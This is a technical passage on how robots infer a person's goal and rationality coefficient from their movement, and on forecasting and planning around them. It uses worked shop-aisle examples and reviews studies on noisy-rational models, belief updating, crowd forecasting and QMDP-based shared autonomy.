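Over 16 animations, the version with separate planning and action mistakes correlated at 0.87 with the judgements of 18 people. In a spelling task with 27 people, the version with all three kinds of mistake reached 0.86. Simpler models sometimes did slightly better. In the gem puzzle, noise alone was enough to explain accidental steps. In the spelling task, the noisy-rational model also worked well for planning mistakes that took only a move or two to undo.

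Alanqary and colleagues designed these mistakes themselves, so the results show how people interpret errors but don't measure how often shoppers make them. They do suggest where extra detail in the model might help. Noise is probably enough to describe a step around a trolley, but a goal mistake better describes a shopper who walks to the wrong shelf and doubles back.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat planning effort as a hidden quantity. In their model, the person runs a planning procedure that improves its answer step by step, and may stop early. The software infers the stopping point together with the goal. Someone who stops early can still get an easy choice right but miss a distant consequence. Models that use ordinary noise do not account for how much thought a choice needs.

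The model matched or beat noisy-rational models at inferring a goal from a route, inferring what a speaker meant and predicting people's chess moves. The inferred effort correlated with players' skill and the difficulty of the task. None of these tasks required a robot to move around someone. Another systematic limit is limited memory, which Chen and colleagues built into their model of drivers in 2018.

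People can also repeat the same error. In the ordinary noisy-rational model, each choice is independent of earlier ones, so a shopper who has already gone right three times is no more likely to do it again. The Boltzmann policy distribution, proposed in 2022, applies the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single actions. Each person is assumed to follow one policy drawn from this distribution, so once the robot has observed an odd habit a few times, it predicts that the habit will continue.

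### Counting the same move twice

The probabilities from the noisy-rational formula also depend on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose the software distinguishes a left step that starts with the left foot from one that starts with the right, and both have an extra cost of 0 for shelf A. At β = 2, the weights are now 1, 1, 0.135 and 0.018. The probability of going left rises from 0.867 to 0.929, although nothing about the person has changed.

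This also distorts what the robot infers. A straight step should not favour either shelf, but after the split its probability is 0.063 for someone who wants A and 0.115 for someone who wants B, because the extra left move takes more probability from the other moves under A. If the robot starts with equal belief in both shelves and the person takes five straight steps, its belief in B rises to 95% solely because of how the moves are listed.

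Merging duplicates by hand works for a short list, but it is harder when the options are whole paths, because an open floor has endless nearly identical paths. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether such near-copies affect people's choices. Online participants picked a route across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. In one group, people could go left or take an equally short route on the right, and 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 people had the same left route but three similar routes on the right. The noisy-rational model predicted that only 23% of them would go left, but 41% did.

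Their alternative, LESS, divides each path's weight by a measure of how many similar paths there are. In the aisle, it would halve the weight of each of the two left moves and bring the total back to 0.867. In the grid experiment, it predicted that 47.5% would go left. With so few people, the difference from 41% could be chance.

Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm to show how to carry a mug, for example by keeping it away from a laptop. To infer a preference from a demonstration, the robot has to compare it with a sample of other possible paths. In the laptop task, with one demonstration and up to 100 sampled paths, the robot's conclusions varied less from sample to sample with LESS than with the ordinary formula. With 300 or more paths, the difference was not significant. When the team pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the ordinary formula gave more consistent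 conclusions. The team couldn't check which conclusions were correct, because it had no independent record of what people preferred.

### Setting β

A designer who has recordings of people with known goals can fit β to them. The best-fitting value makes the model's average extra cost equal to the average in the recordings. Suppose 100 steps by people heading for shelf A include 70 left, 20 straight and 10 right. The average extra cost is 0.4, which gives a β of about 1.06. If the steps were 60 left, 40 straight and none right, the average and β would be the same, but the model would predict about eight right steps that nobody took. Comparing the predicted and observed frequencies of individual moves before trusting the fit would reveal such a mismatch.

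A fixed β is easy to test and suits a robot that meets many strangers briefly, but a good value for one task may be poor for another. Alanqary and colleagues gave every action a cost of 1 in both tasks, yet the best-fitting coefficient for the noisy-rational model was 0.125 in the gem puzzle and 2.0 in the spelling task. The gap might be larger, because 0.125 was the lowest value they tried.

People's error rates also vary within a task. Hanina, Mirsky and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Human Rationality in Ad-hoc Teamwork*, analysed 720 runs in which 45 people moved a worker to a goal on a grid. At about 60% of the positions people visited, they almost always took a shortest route. At another 10% they almost never did, but most of those positions had only one visitor. Hanina and colleagues calculated rationality from the share of best moves, without considering how much worse the other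 moves were. Even a constant β predicts more errors where two moves are almost equally good, so the data are better evidence against a single error rate than against a single β.

A fixed value can also make the robot too confident about a person's goal when the person behaves erratically. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, examined a related formula that compares the optimal plan containing all the observed moves with the optimal plan that omits at least one. In their example, someone sets off towards one of three goals and then walks in circles, returning to the same point each time. With the coefficient at 0.1, the probability of that goal rises from 42% on the first visit to this point to 48% on the tenth, although the circling is no evidence for it. Masters and Sardina propose measuring how rational the person's behaviour has been and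 reducing the robot's confidence accordingly.

Fitting β to each person makes more sense for someone who works with the same robot every day. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, asked 47 people to guess what item a simulated agent was collecting parts for. A model of their guesses fitted better when each person had their own setting for one kind of bounded rationality. This is weak support, because the researchers chose and scored each setting on the same answers, and the participants were watching an agent move rather than acting themselves.

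Individual fitting also needs a lot of data, and most shoppers will leave before the robot has collected enough for a precise estimate. With a true β of about 1, an estimate from 20 steps in the aisle has a standard error of about 0.35, so an estimate of 1.06 is compatible with true values from about 0.4 to 1.7.

The robot can instead infer β during the encounter by including it in the belief. Two shelves and three possible values of β make six combinations, whose probabilities the robot updates together. The robot can then become less confident when a person's actions stop fitting the model, though it needs a few steps to adjust. Inferring β seems the best choice when the list of intentions may be incomplete.

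A model can account for brief lapses by mixing deliberate and random action. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, assume that the person takes the single best action half the time and otherwise chooses at random from 25 velocities. The best action therefore has a probability of 52% and each of the others 2%. An earlier version of this mixture, in *Toward Safe and Efficient Human-Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling* (2021), uses the noisy-rational formula for the deliberate part.

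In the aisle, combining 90% deliberate action at β = 2 with 10% random action gives probabilities of 0.813 for left, 0.139 for straight and 0.048 for right. A right step is three times as likely as without the random part. A left step favours shelf A over B by 17 to 1 instead of 55 to 1, so a shopper who steps aside to pick up a glove distorts the robot's belief less. Unlike the catch-all intention, the random part doesn't imply that the person will keep behaving strangely.

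Allowing for random actions widens the forecast of what a person will do. In simulations by Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, planning further ahead improved the robot's route up to a point and then made it worse, which they attribute to the random actions in their model. They kept the share of random actions at one half when they ran the planner on a real robot. That share seems high for ordinary shoppers, so a designer should estimate it from recordings.

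To represent habits, which random action can't capture, the mixture in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* includes a default policy that reflects social norms. If shoppers go straight ahead by habit half the time and choose deliberately with β = 2 the other half, someone who wants shelf A goes straight 56% of the time and left 43%. Going straight is then the most likely move, which no value of β could produce alone.

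A noisy-rational model with a few possible values of β and a small random share is a sensible starting point for a robot in a shop, plus a habit if the recordings contain one. The robot can use a different model for safety. In their small road-crossing test, Hu and colleagues updated the belief using a bell-shaped distribution around the middle of each type's box, but used the whole box to determine which movements the robot had to guard against.

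## Updating the belief and forecasting movement

After each step, the robot has to update its estimates of the person's intention and β before it can forecast where the person will be in the next few seconds.

### One belief over pairs

The robot treats every combination of a candidate intention and a value of β as a separate hypothesis. After each move it applies Bayes' rule to all of them:

new belief in a pair = old belief in the pair × P(action | intention, β) ÷ total

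The total is the sum of these products over every pair, so the new beliefs add up to one.

Suppose the robot in the aisle allows for two values of β: 2 for a person who rarely errs and 0.5 for one who errs often. The robot starts with a belief of 0.25 in each of the four pairs of shelf and β, and the person then steps left.

| Pair | Probability of a left step | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
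| Shelf A, β = 2 | 0.867 | 0.25 | 0.550 |
| Shelf A, β = 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.25 | 0.321 |
| Shelf B, β = 2 | 0.016 | 0.25 | 0.010 |
| Shelf B, β = 0.5 | 0.186 | 0.25 | 0.118 |

Before rounding, the two rows for shelf A add up to 0.872.

The robot needs to track pairs of shelf and β because the two estimates depend on each other. If the person is heading for A, there is now a 63% chance that β is 2. If they are heading for B, the chance is only 8%, because someone who rarely errs would hardly ever step left on the way there. Separate beliefs about the shelf and β would not capture this dependence.

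If the person then steps right, each shelf again has a probability of 0.5. The probability that β = 0.5 rises to 0.873 because, whichever shelf the person wants, one of the two steps was the worst possible move.

### Purposeful walking that looks erratic

Now suppose the person instead walks straight twice, heading for a shelf C that is at the far end of the aisle and isn't on the robot's list. Starting from the same equal beliefs, the robot again ends up with a probability of 0.5 on each listed shelf and 0.873 on β = 0.5.

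The results are identical because the costs in the aisle never change, so the probability of a series of steps depends only on their number and their total extra cost. For shelf A, a left step has an extra cost of 0 and a right step has an extra cost of 2. For shelf B, these are reversed. A straight step has an extra cost of 1 for either shelf. A left step and a right step therefore total 2 for either shelf, as do two straight steps, so the robot can't distinguish someone who wavers between two shelves from someone who walks directly to a third.

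Adding C to the list separates them. For a person who wants C, a straight step has no extra cost and a step to either side has an extra cost of 1. There are now six pairs, which start with equal probabilities.

| Steps taken | List | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C | Belief in β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | A, B | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.873 |
| Straight, straight | A, B | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.873 |
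| Left, right | A, B, C | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.286 | 0.872 |
| Straight, straight | A, B, C | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.792 | 0.378 |

The error also affects the forecast. After two straight steps, the robot without C on its list rates another straight step as the least likely next move, with a probability of 28%, compared with 36% each for left and right. With C on the list, the probability of a straight step is 62%. A low β spreads the forecast out but doesn't shift it towards the missing goal.

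### Reading a low β

A low β therefore indicates that the person's steps fit the model badly, whatever the reason. The person may be distracted, walking towards something that isn't on the list, avoiding a puddle that the robot can't see, or acting on costs that the designer got wrong. A robot that only has to get past the person can leave more room in all of these cases. A robot that offers help needs to know the reason, because a hesitant shopper may want directions to shelf A, while someone on the way to shelf C does not.

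The belief in the intentions gives no such warning, because Bayes' rule makes it add up to 1 however badly every candidate fits. In an example from the 2021 paper *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, a simulated robot arm was made to follow the best path to a goal that was missing from its list. One of the two listed goals fitted the path less badly than the other, and the belief in it quickly rose to 1. If the robot had used that belief to set its share of the control, it would have taken over completely and headed for the wrong goal.

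Instead, the team estimated β separately for each listed goal:

estimated β = (number of steps × number of values in each action) ÷ (2 × extra cost so far)

The extra effort is the effort of the path so far plus the best way to finish it, minus the effort of the best path to that goal from the start. If someone has wasted twice as much effort in the same number of steps, the estimate is half as large. In the test, the estimate stayed low enough for both listed goals that the robot left the person in full control. The team treats an intention as missing when the estimate is below a chosen threshold for every candidate.

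Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) found in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that a threshold can fail in both directions. They asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included three things a person might care about: moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right preference with a high β. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own body, a preference the model didn't include, the robot correctly gave most of its belief to the lowest values of β.

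From a different starting position, however, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot wrongly inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The opposite error occurred when people tried to keep the cup near the table. The model's best path lowered the cup at once, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration could leave the robot uncertain about this preference even though it was on its list. The robot clearly identified the preference only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

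The robot can make a similar mistake in the aisle. Suppose the person is heading for an unlisted display on the near side of shelf A and alternates between left and straight. After four steps, the robot's belief in A is 0.913, although its belief in β = 0.5 is also above one half. Only varied observations can reveal the mistake. Bobu and colleagues warn that a richer set of hypotheses makes this kind of mistake more likely, because a wrong candidate will more often explain the person's actions fairly well.

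Even so, estimating β can limit the damage. In a second study by the same team, 12 people pushed on the arm to correct it while it worked. One version of the robot learned from every push, while the other estimated β and learned less from pushes that its model explained badly. When people corrected something the model didn't include, the second version ended up significantly closer to the behaviour they had been asked to teach, but there was no significant difference when the model did include it. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes with the second version, though they didn't rate its understanding of the task significantly higher.

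The total in Bayes' rule is a more direct check because it measures how well the whole list predicted each step. Multiplying the totals for five straight steps gives the probability the model assigned to the whole path. With only A and B on the list, this is 0.14%. A model that picks every move at random would assign the same path 0.41%, so the robot's model predicted it worse than random guessing would. Adding a catch-all candidate or including β = 0 among the possible values makes this comparison automatic. Neither can identify shelf C, so the robot still needs a source of new candidates.

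### Can more observation separate goals from mistakes?

With C on the list and only two possible values of β, a few more steps would settle the question, but in general no amount of observation is enough. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's goal into behaviour, including all their mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal.

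For example, a person who always steps left may want shelf A and always choose the best move, or may want shelf B and always choose the worst. Both explanations predict every step perfectly. The proof holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing more of their behavior would not show which explanation is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation also fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Inverting a sensible explanation takes only a short extra instruction, so "wants B and always gets it wrong" is about as simple as "wants A and gets it right". Some empty explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, are simpler than the sensible one. The ranking depends on the programming language, and someone could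 invent a language that favours the sensible explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect the problem to persist in any reasonable one.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that an observer needs assumptions that can't come from observing behaviour. One such assumption in the noisy-rational model is that β is never negative, so a worse action is never more likely than a better one. The list of candidate intentions is another. Both are reasonable, but the designer should write them down so that an assessor can question them.

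If two explanations of a person's movement predict the same steps, a robot that only has to avoid the person doesn't have to choose between them. It does have to choose when it fetches something for the person. The explanations can also lead to different forecasts when the shop changes. If the staff move a product from A on the left to B on the right, someone who wants the product will start going right, while someone who follows a fixed rule will keep going left.

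### Turning the belief into an occupancy forecast

To forecast movement, the robot assumes each pair in turn is correct. It starts with all the probability on the person's current position, then divides it among the positions the person could reach in one step, using the action probabilities for that pair. It repeats this from each new position until it has looked far enough ahead. Finally, it multiplies each pair's result by the belief in that pair and adds the products.

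After the first left step in the aisle, the belief in shelf A is 0.872, and the forecast for two steps later is as follows.

| Position compared with now | Probability |
|---|---|
| Two places to the left | 50.0% |
| One place to the left | 22.6% |
| No change | 14.8% |
| One place to the right | 7.8% |
| Two places to the right | 4.9% |

The robot has to forecast both steps for each pair before averaging over the pairs. If it averaged the action probabilities first and used that average for both steps, it would put the chance of two steps to the right at 1.9% instead of 4.9%. This shortcut treats each step as if the person chose a shelf afresh, but someone who goes right once is probably heading for B and will probably go right again. A robot planning to pass on the right would underestimate the risk by more than half.

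The full calculation takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to consider every possible move from every place the person might have reached, for every pair of β value and goal. With 5 values of β, 10 goals and 96 possible moves, there are 4,800 combinations for each place. If the person could be anywhere on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, that makes 12 million combinations for each time step.

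Lu, Bui and colleagues reduce the computation by sampling in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. Their software creates 8,192 simulated copies of the person, called particles, and assigns each one a fixed pair drawn at random according to the belief. In the aisle example, about 55% of the particles would be heading for shelf A with β = 2. Each particle then takes random steps with the probabilities for its pair. The forecast for a cell at a given moment is the share of particles in it, smoothed to fill the gaps between particles.

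The particles don't affect one another, so a graphics processor can move them all at once. The team timed this for one person, with the 5 values of β, 10 goals and 96 moves from the example above.

| How the software ran | 2 steps ahead | 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, plain Python | 0.130 s | 2.493 s |
| Ordinary processor, compiled | 0.050 s | 0.229 s |
| Graphics processor, not compiled | 2.826 s | 3.253 s |
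| Graphics processor, compiled | 0.007 s | 0.008 s |

The last figure amounts to about 125 forecasts a second. Lu and colleagues describe the method as 300 times faster, but that is relative to plain Python. It is about 29 times faster than compiled software on an ordinary processor. That is still a useful gain, because the compiled software takes 0.229 seconds per forecast, and someone walking at 1.42 metres per second covers about 33 centimetres in that time.

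Sampling can't reliably estimate very small probabilities. If the true probability that the person will be in a cell is 0.01%, on average fewer than one of the 8,192 particles will be there.

### Several people and whole paths

With several people in the room, the robot can make a separate forecast for each. Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, combine these forecasts by assuming that people move independently:

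P(collision with anyone) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Here p₁ is the probability of a collision with the first person, p₂ with the second, and so on. People do affect one another, as when two friends walk side by side or strangers step out of each other's way. Bajcsy and colleagues hypothesize that a robot that infers β will handle these interactions, because steps that the model predicts poorly will lower its estimate of β and widen the forecast. Their demonstration, with two flying robots and two people, was too small to test this for crowds.

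In their 2026 trials, Lu and colleagues instead combined the forecasts by taking the highest probability that any one person would be in each cell. This is simpler but can understate the risk. If two people each have an 8% chance of being in the robot's way, the highest value is 8%, while the formula above gives 15.4%. The team's planner heavily penalised positions where the collision probability was 10% or more, so the choice of method would decide whether the robot avoided that position.

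An occupancy forecast also gives a separate probability for each moment, whereas the robot needs the chance of a collision at any time along its path. Calculating that exactly would require following every route the person might take. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues instead use the highest probability at any single moment. They acknowledge that this is optimistic, but expect the robot to correct its plan as new forecasts arrive. This expectation is reasonable only if the robot can still stop or turn in time.

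### Does inferring β help?

Fisac and colleagues tested this in 2018 by recording 48 walks by 16 people and replaying them to a simulated quadcopter, which had to cross the same space without a collision. In one version, the robot inferred β from about ten possible values. The other two versions fixed β at either 0.05, so that the robot hardly relied on its model, or 10, so that it relied on the model almost completely.

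When people walked directly to a goal the robot knew about, all three versions were about equally safe and fast. In the second setting, people had to walk around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about. The robot that inferred β generally kept further from the person than either of the others and also reached its goal sooner.

In the third setting, people walked to two known goals and then back to their starting point, which was not on the robot's list of goals. The three versions kept similar distances from the person, but the one that inferred β finished several seconds sooner, plausibly because it could move confidently during the first two legs and cautiously during the third, while a robot with a fixed β had to treat all three alike.

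These results support inferring β over choosing an extreme value. They are weaker evidence against a well-chosen fixed value, because 0.05 and 10 differ by a factor of 200 and the team tested nothing in between. The people were also recorded without a robot present, so they couldn't react to it. On the third leg, the robot still could not predict where people were going and only accounted for its forecasts getting worse.

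In their 2026 trials, Lu and colleagues tested a similar approach with real people, who walked to randomly assigned goals in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room. The robot used five values of β and forecast three seconds ahead. With five people and 21 possible goals, the software produced 11 forecasts a second, slightly more than the planner could use. With two people and eight goals, it produced 45 a second, and the robot reached its top speed of 1.1 metres per second.

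There were near-misses, which the team attributes to errors in tracking people and to mismatches between its model and how they moved. It doesn't report how many, so the trials show that the method can keep up with several people but don't measure how safe it is. Some forecasts passed through obstacles because the measure of progress towards a goal didn't always account for them. The model also ignored the fact that people often changed course in response to the robot. Faster computing wouldn't fix these problems. The tracking camera was fixed in the room, and a robot that relies on its own camera may lose sight of people more often.

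The robot was too cautious at first because the forecasts for several people filled most of the free space. The software was then changed to rule out fast movements for anyone the camera detected standing still. This frees up space around them, but the robot may have less warning when one of them sets off again. Lu and colleagues did not compare inferred and fixed values of β, so the 2018 experiment remains the more direct evidence on that question.

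### Intentions that change midway

Plain Bayesian updating assumes that the person's intention stays the same. Suppose a shopper takes five steps left towards shelf A, remembers something and takes five steps right towards shelf B. After all ten steps, the robot still gives B a probability of only 0.5, the same as A. It also gives β = 0.5 a probability above 0.999, so the change of mind looks like irrationality, although every step was the best one for what the shopper wanted at the time. An unlisted intention can have the same effect.

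One remedy is to give the person a small chance of switching before each step. Suppose there is a 5% chance per step that someone heading for one shelf switches to the other, and that β is fixed at 2 to keep the arithmetic simple. The robot first adjusts its belief:

belief in A before the step = 0.95 × old belief in A + 0.05 × old belief in B

The robot then applies Bayes' rule. After five left steps, its belief in A is 0.999. One right step raises its belief in B to 0.745, and a second raises it to 0.993. If the model didn't allow for the person switching intentions, the belief in A would still be above 0.999 after both right steps.

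However, a robot that adapts quickly also overreacts to incidental movements. If the shopper took that one right step only to avoid a trolley, the robot would still consider B about three times as likely as A. It would recover after the next left step, when the probability of A returns to 0.955, but by then it may have started to move into the shopper's path. A lower chance of switching makes the robot steadier but slower to notice real changes. Recordings from the shop are the best guide to the right value. This value may also depend on where the person is, since few people turn back just before they reach a shelf.

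Gradually forgetting old observations has a similar effect. Fisac and colleagues do this by moving their belief about β slightly towards equal probabilities between updates. With two shelves, replacing 10% of the belief with equal probabilities before each step gives exactly the same result as the 5% chance of switching. A more drastic method is to use only the most recent steps. For forecasting traffic, *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) suggests that five values of β and the two previous time steps can be enough. Using so few steps lets the belief adapt fast, but when a shopper steps around a trolley, that one step makes up half of the evidence.

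Lu and colleagues reset the belief when someone leaves a goal, but this doesn't help with a shopper who turns round in the middle of the aisle. It also doesn't help during the forecast, because each particle keeps the same goal for the full three seconds.

Tasks with many steps raise another difficulty, because some of what the person has already done may still be useful after they change their goal. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) studied this in a kitchen where a person and a robot take turns to cook and only the person knows which of 30 recipes they are making. The robot has many possible sequences of actions for each recipe. It infers that the person has switched recipes when the past actions it still considers relevant no longer fit any recipe.

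The robot then decides which past actions to keep. It first discards the actions that are useful for the fewest recipes, so it keeps an action like fetching fruit, which is useful for many, for longer. It stops when the remaining actions could all belong to the same recipe, then adds the latest action. Since several histories may be plausible, it keeps up to three and considers all of them when choosing its own next action.

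The team simulated all 870 ordered pairs of a first and a second recipe, three times each. Some simulated people never changed recipe, some changed once at a random point, and some changed once and also made a mistake at 10% of steps. The team mainly compared its method with an earlier one that, like the aisle example, assigns a probability to the person switching before each update.

When the person never changed recipe, both methods made their last wrong guess about halfway through. When the person did switch, the new method identified the second recipe sooner, guessed correctly more often and needed fewer extra steps to finish the meal. This was also true when the person made mistakes. But the new method added both memory management and actions chosen to encourage the person to reveal the recipe, so the results don't establish how much each contributed to the improvement.

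In a demonstration on a real robot, one of the researchers began making a berry smoothie, then put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. The robot soon inferred that the researcher was making a fruit parfait and fetched oatmeal. The older method struggled to identify the parfait until the last step. This is only an illustration, because there was one participant, who already knew how the system worked.

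The kitchen also avoids some of the problems of an aisle. The person described each action aloud, so the robot didn't have to recognise it from a camera image. Nobody could wait or repeat an action, and every recipe was on the list. If the person had switched to an unlisted recipe, the same rule would have made the robot search for a listed one that fitted. The robot took 2 to 5 seconds to choose each action, which is acceptable between cooking steps but far too slow when someone is walking towards it. For the aisle, a small chance of switching at every step and a reset when the person leaves a shelf would be better.

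### Forecasts learned from recorded paths

A robot can also use a neural network trained on recorded paths to predict a person's movement over the next few seconds directly, without reasoning about goals. Lu and colleagues object that these networks need a lot of computing power, may be too slow to run in real time and are hard to inspect, which makes them difficult to use where safety is critical. Their own method needs only the possible goals and a model of how people walk, not training data.

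The point about speed is the weakest of the three, since a graphics processor can also speed up a neural network. Lu and colleagues didn't run a learned predictor in their trials, so they have no measurements to support the comparison. The point about inspection is stronger, because errors in a goal-based forecast are much easier to trace than a network's. An engineer can check whether the goal was missing, the map was out of date or the belief about β was too high.

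A learned predictor has an advantage when a person's goal is missing from the list, which is the case that causes the most trouble for a goal-based predictor. Recordings of people in aisles would include many who keep walking straight ahead. A network trained on them could predict, without a list of goals, that the person heading to C will take another straight step. The goal-based robot gives that step the lowest probability. A network can also take the robot's planned moves as input, as Schmerling and colleagues' did in 2017, and so learn how people respond to a robot. But if the shop moves its shelves, the designer can update a list of goals immediately, while the network may need new recordings.

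Designers can also combine the two, as Ghose and colleagues did by keeping an explicit list of recipes and training a model to estimate which one the person was making. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision rules, trained on sequences sampled from a total of 300,000. It correctly identified the recipe in 86.8% of the sequences held back for testing. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, performed about as well but was much slower, so the team chose the random forest. The training and test sequences came from the same set of simulated recipes, so the model may be less accurate with real cooks.

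A builder with recordings from the site can compare the approaches before a robot operates there. The software replays each walk and records the probability that each method gave to where the person went next. If walks to unlisted goals are rare, a good average over all walks could hide very poor forecasts for them, so the builder should score them separately.

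## Choosing an action when several intentions remain possible

The forecast gives the chance that the person will be in each place, but the robot still has to decide what to do. After the person's first step to the left, the robot's belief is 0.872 for shelf A and 0.128 for shelf B. Suppose it has four choices:

- Pass on the right. This costs 1 if the person wants A, but 20 if they want B, because the robot would be in their way.
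- Pass on the left. This costs 20 if the person wants A and 1 if they want B.
- Wait until the person has gone. This costs 4 either way.
- Watch for one more step. This costs 0.5 and leaves the same choices.

The expected cost of an action is its average cost over the person's possible intentions, weighted by the robot's belief in each. For passing on the right, it is 0.872 × 1 + 0.128 × 20, which gives 3.44 if the belief is not rounded first. The value of watching depends on what the robot would do after each step the person might take.

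| Person's next step | Probability | Belief in A afterwards | Best choice then | Expected cost of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.662 | 0.966 | Pass on the right | 1.64 |
| Straight | 0.201 | 0.813 | Wait | 4 |
| Right | 0.137 | 0.5 | Wait | 4 |

Watching once and then deciding therefore has an expected cost of 0.5 + 0.662 × 1.64 + 0.338 × 4 = 2.94, which is lower than that of passing or waiting now. Watching is worthwhile only because the robot would act differently after different steps. A straight step suits both shelves equally well, but it still lowers the belief in A because it makes a low β more likely, which weakens the evidence from the first left step.

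Planning rules differ in how much of this calculation they do. The table lists six of them, from the least foresight to the most.

| Planning rule | First move in the aisle | Cost the robot expects |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the likeliest intention | Pass on the right | 1.00 |
| Minimise expected cost under the current belief | Pass on the right | 3.44 |
| Guard against the worst candidate | Wait | 4.00 |
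| Assume the intention will be known after the next step (QMDP) | Watch | 1.50 |
| Make a contingency plan | Watch | 3.00 |
| Solve the full POMDP | Watch | 2.82 |

### Deciding as if nothing more will be learned

A robot can treat the most likely intention as certain and plan only for that one. This rule takes the least computation because it needs only one plan. In the aisle, the robot passes on the right and expects a cost of 1, but the true expected cost is 3.44. It would make the same choice if its belief in shelf A were 0.51, although the true expected cost would then be over 10.

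Minimising expected cost takes more computation, because the robot has to score each action under every candidate intention. Here it leads to the same action, but the robot calculates the expected cost correctly and would wait if its belief in A fell below 0.842. The decision is sensitive to the costs the designer chose. If getting in the person's way cost 25 instead of 20, the robot would wait even at its present belief.

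This rule also doesn't account for what the robot will learn. That matters most when the robot plans a whole path, because a single path has to suit both shelves for its full length. It is much easier to find a path that suits both for one second than for five.

Under the worst-case rule, the robot picks the action whose highest possible cost is lowest. Passing on either side could cost 20, and waiting always costs 4. Watching could cost 4.5, since the robot might still have to wait afterwards, so it waits now. It would wait even with a belief of 0.999 in shelf A, because the rule ignores how likely each candidate is until the robot removes it from the list. The rule needs little computation for two shelves, but more as the number of candidates and the number of actions each person might take increase.

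### Assuming that the answer comes next

QMDP, also called hindsight optimisation, is a shortcut for solving POMDPs that dates from 1995. The robot assumes that it will know the intention for certain after its next action. It scores each action like this:

score of an action = sum over candidates of belief in the candidate × (cost of the action now + lowest possible cost afterwards if that candidate is true)

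If the robot knows the shelf after watching for one more step, it can pass on the correct side at a cost of 1, so the score for watching is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for either shelf. But one more step often leaves the robot unsure, so the real cost of watching once and then deciding is 2.94.

The error comes from minimizing cost before averaging it. A robot has to choose one action and accept its average cost over the candidate intentions, whereas QMDP finds the best action for each intention separately and averages those lowest costs. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, point out that the result can never be higher than the true cost, because it describes the best case for the robot's uncertainty.

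This optimism can make the robot put off decisions. If the person steps left again, passing on the right has a penalty of 1.64, but QMDP still gives watching a penalty of 1.5, so the robot watches again. It passes only after a third left step, when the penalty for passing falls to 1.16. It never chooses to wait, because waiting has a penalty of 4 and watching always has a penalty of 1.5. If the robot could keep watching at a penalty of 0.5 per step, its average total would be about 4, no better than waiting at the start. In a real aisle the person would soon reach the robot, so a designer should increase the penalty for watching as the person approaches.

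QMDP also gives the robot no reason to seek information. Suppose the robot can incur a penalty of 0.6 to move to a spot where it can identify the person's intended shelf with certainty, or a penalty of 0.5 to stand behind a display and see nothing. QMDP calculates total penalties of 1.6 and 1.5 and picks the display, because it assumes the robot will learn the intended shelf either way. To choose actions for the information they provide, the robot needs a planner that predicts how its belief will change.

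This approach is fast because the robot solves one ordinary planning problem for each candidate intention, as if it knew that intention was correct, and then takes a weighted average of the results. It can often solve those problems in advance.

### Helping before the goal is clear

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) applies the QMDP shortcut to robot arms that a person steers with joysticks. Many earlier systems predicted the person's goal and helped only with that goal, so they gave little help while the prediction was uncertain. With QMDP, the arm can move in a direction that serves several goals at once. If three objects stand on the far side of a table, moving forward helps whichever one the person wants. If the hand is midway between two equally likely objects, no movement helps with both, and the arm leaves the choice to the person.

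The person keeps giving commands, so the robot usually gets the information it needs without seeking it. To simplify the arithmetic, the software assumed that the person would stop steering and the robot would finish alone. It also updated its estimate of the person's intention only from their commands. The robot was partly responsible for the arm's movement, so using that movement as evidence would have reinforced whatever estimate it already had.

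Ten people with experience in robotics used the arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster with QMDP than with an older system that helped only with the most likely object, and they used the joysticks less. But their average preference was 2.90 on a scale from 1 (the older system) to 7 (QMDP). With so few people, this was not significantly different from neutral, but some complained that the arm did things they didn't expect. People who liked QMDP let the arm do most of the moving and made small corrections, while those who preferred the older system often steered against it.

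In 2017, Javdani and colleagues added a harder task: using the arm to spear a bite of food with a fork. The predict-first system helped only 31% of the time on average, and took 29.4 seconds to reach the confidence required to start. QMDP helped from the beginning by turning the fork and moving it towards all the bites, and participants preferred it on this task. The calculation ran 50 times a second.

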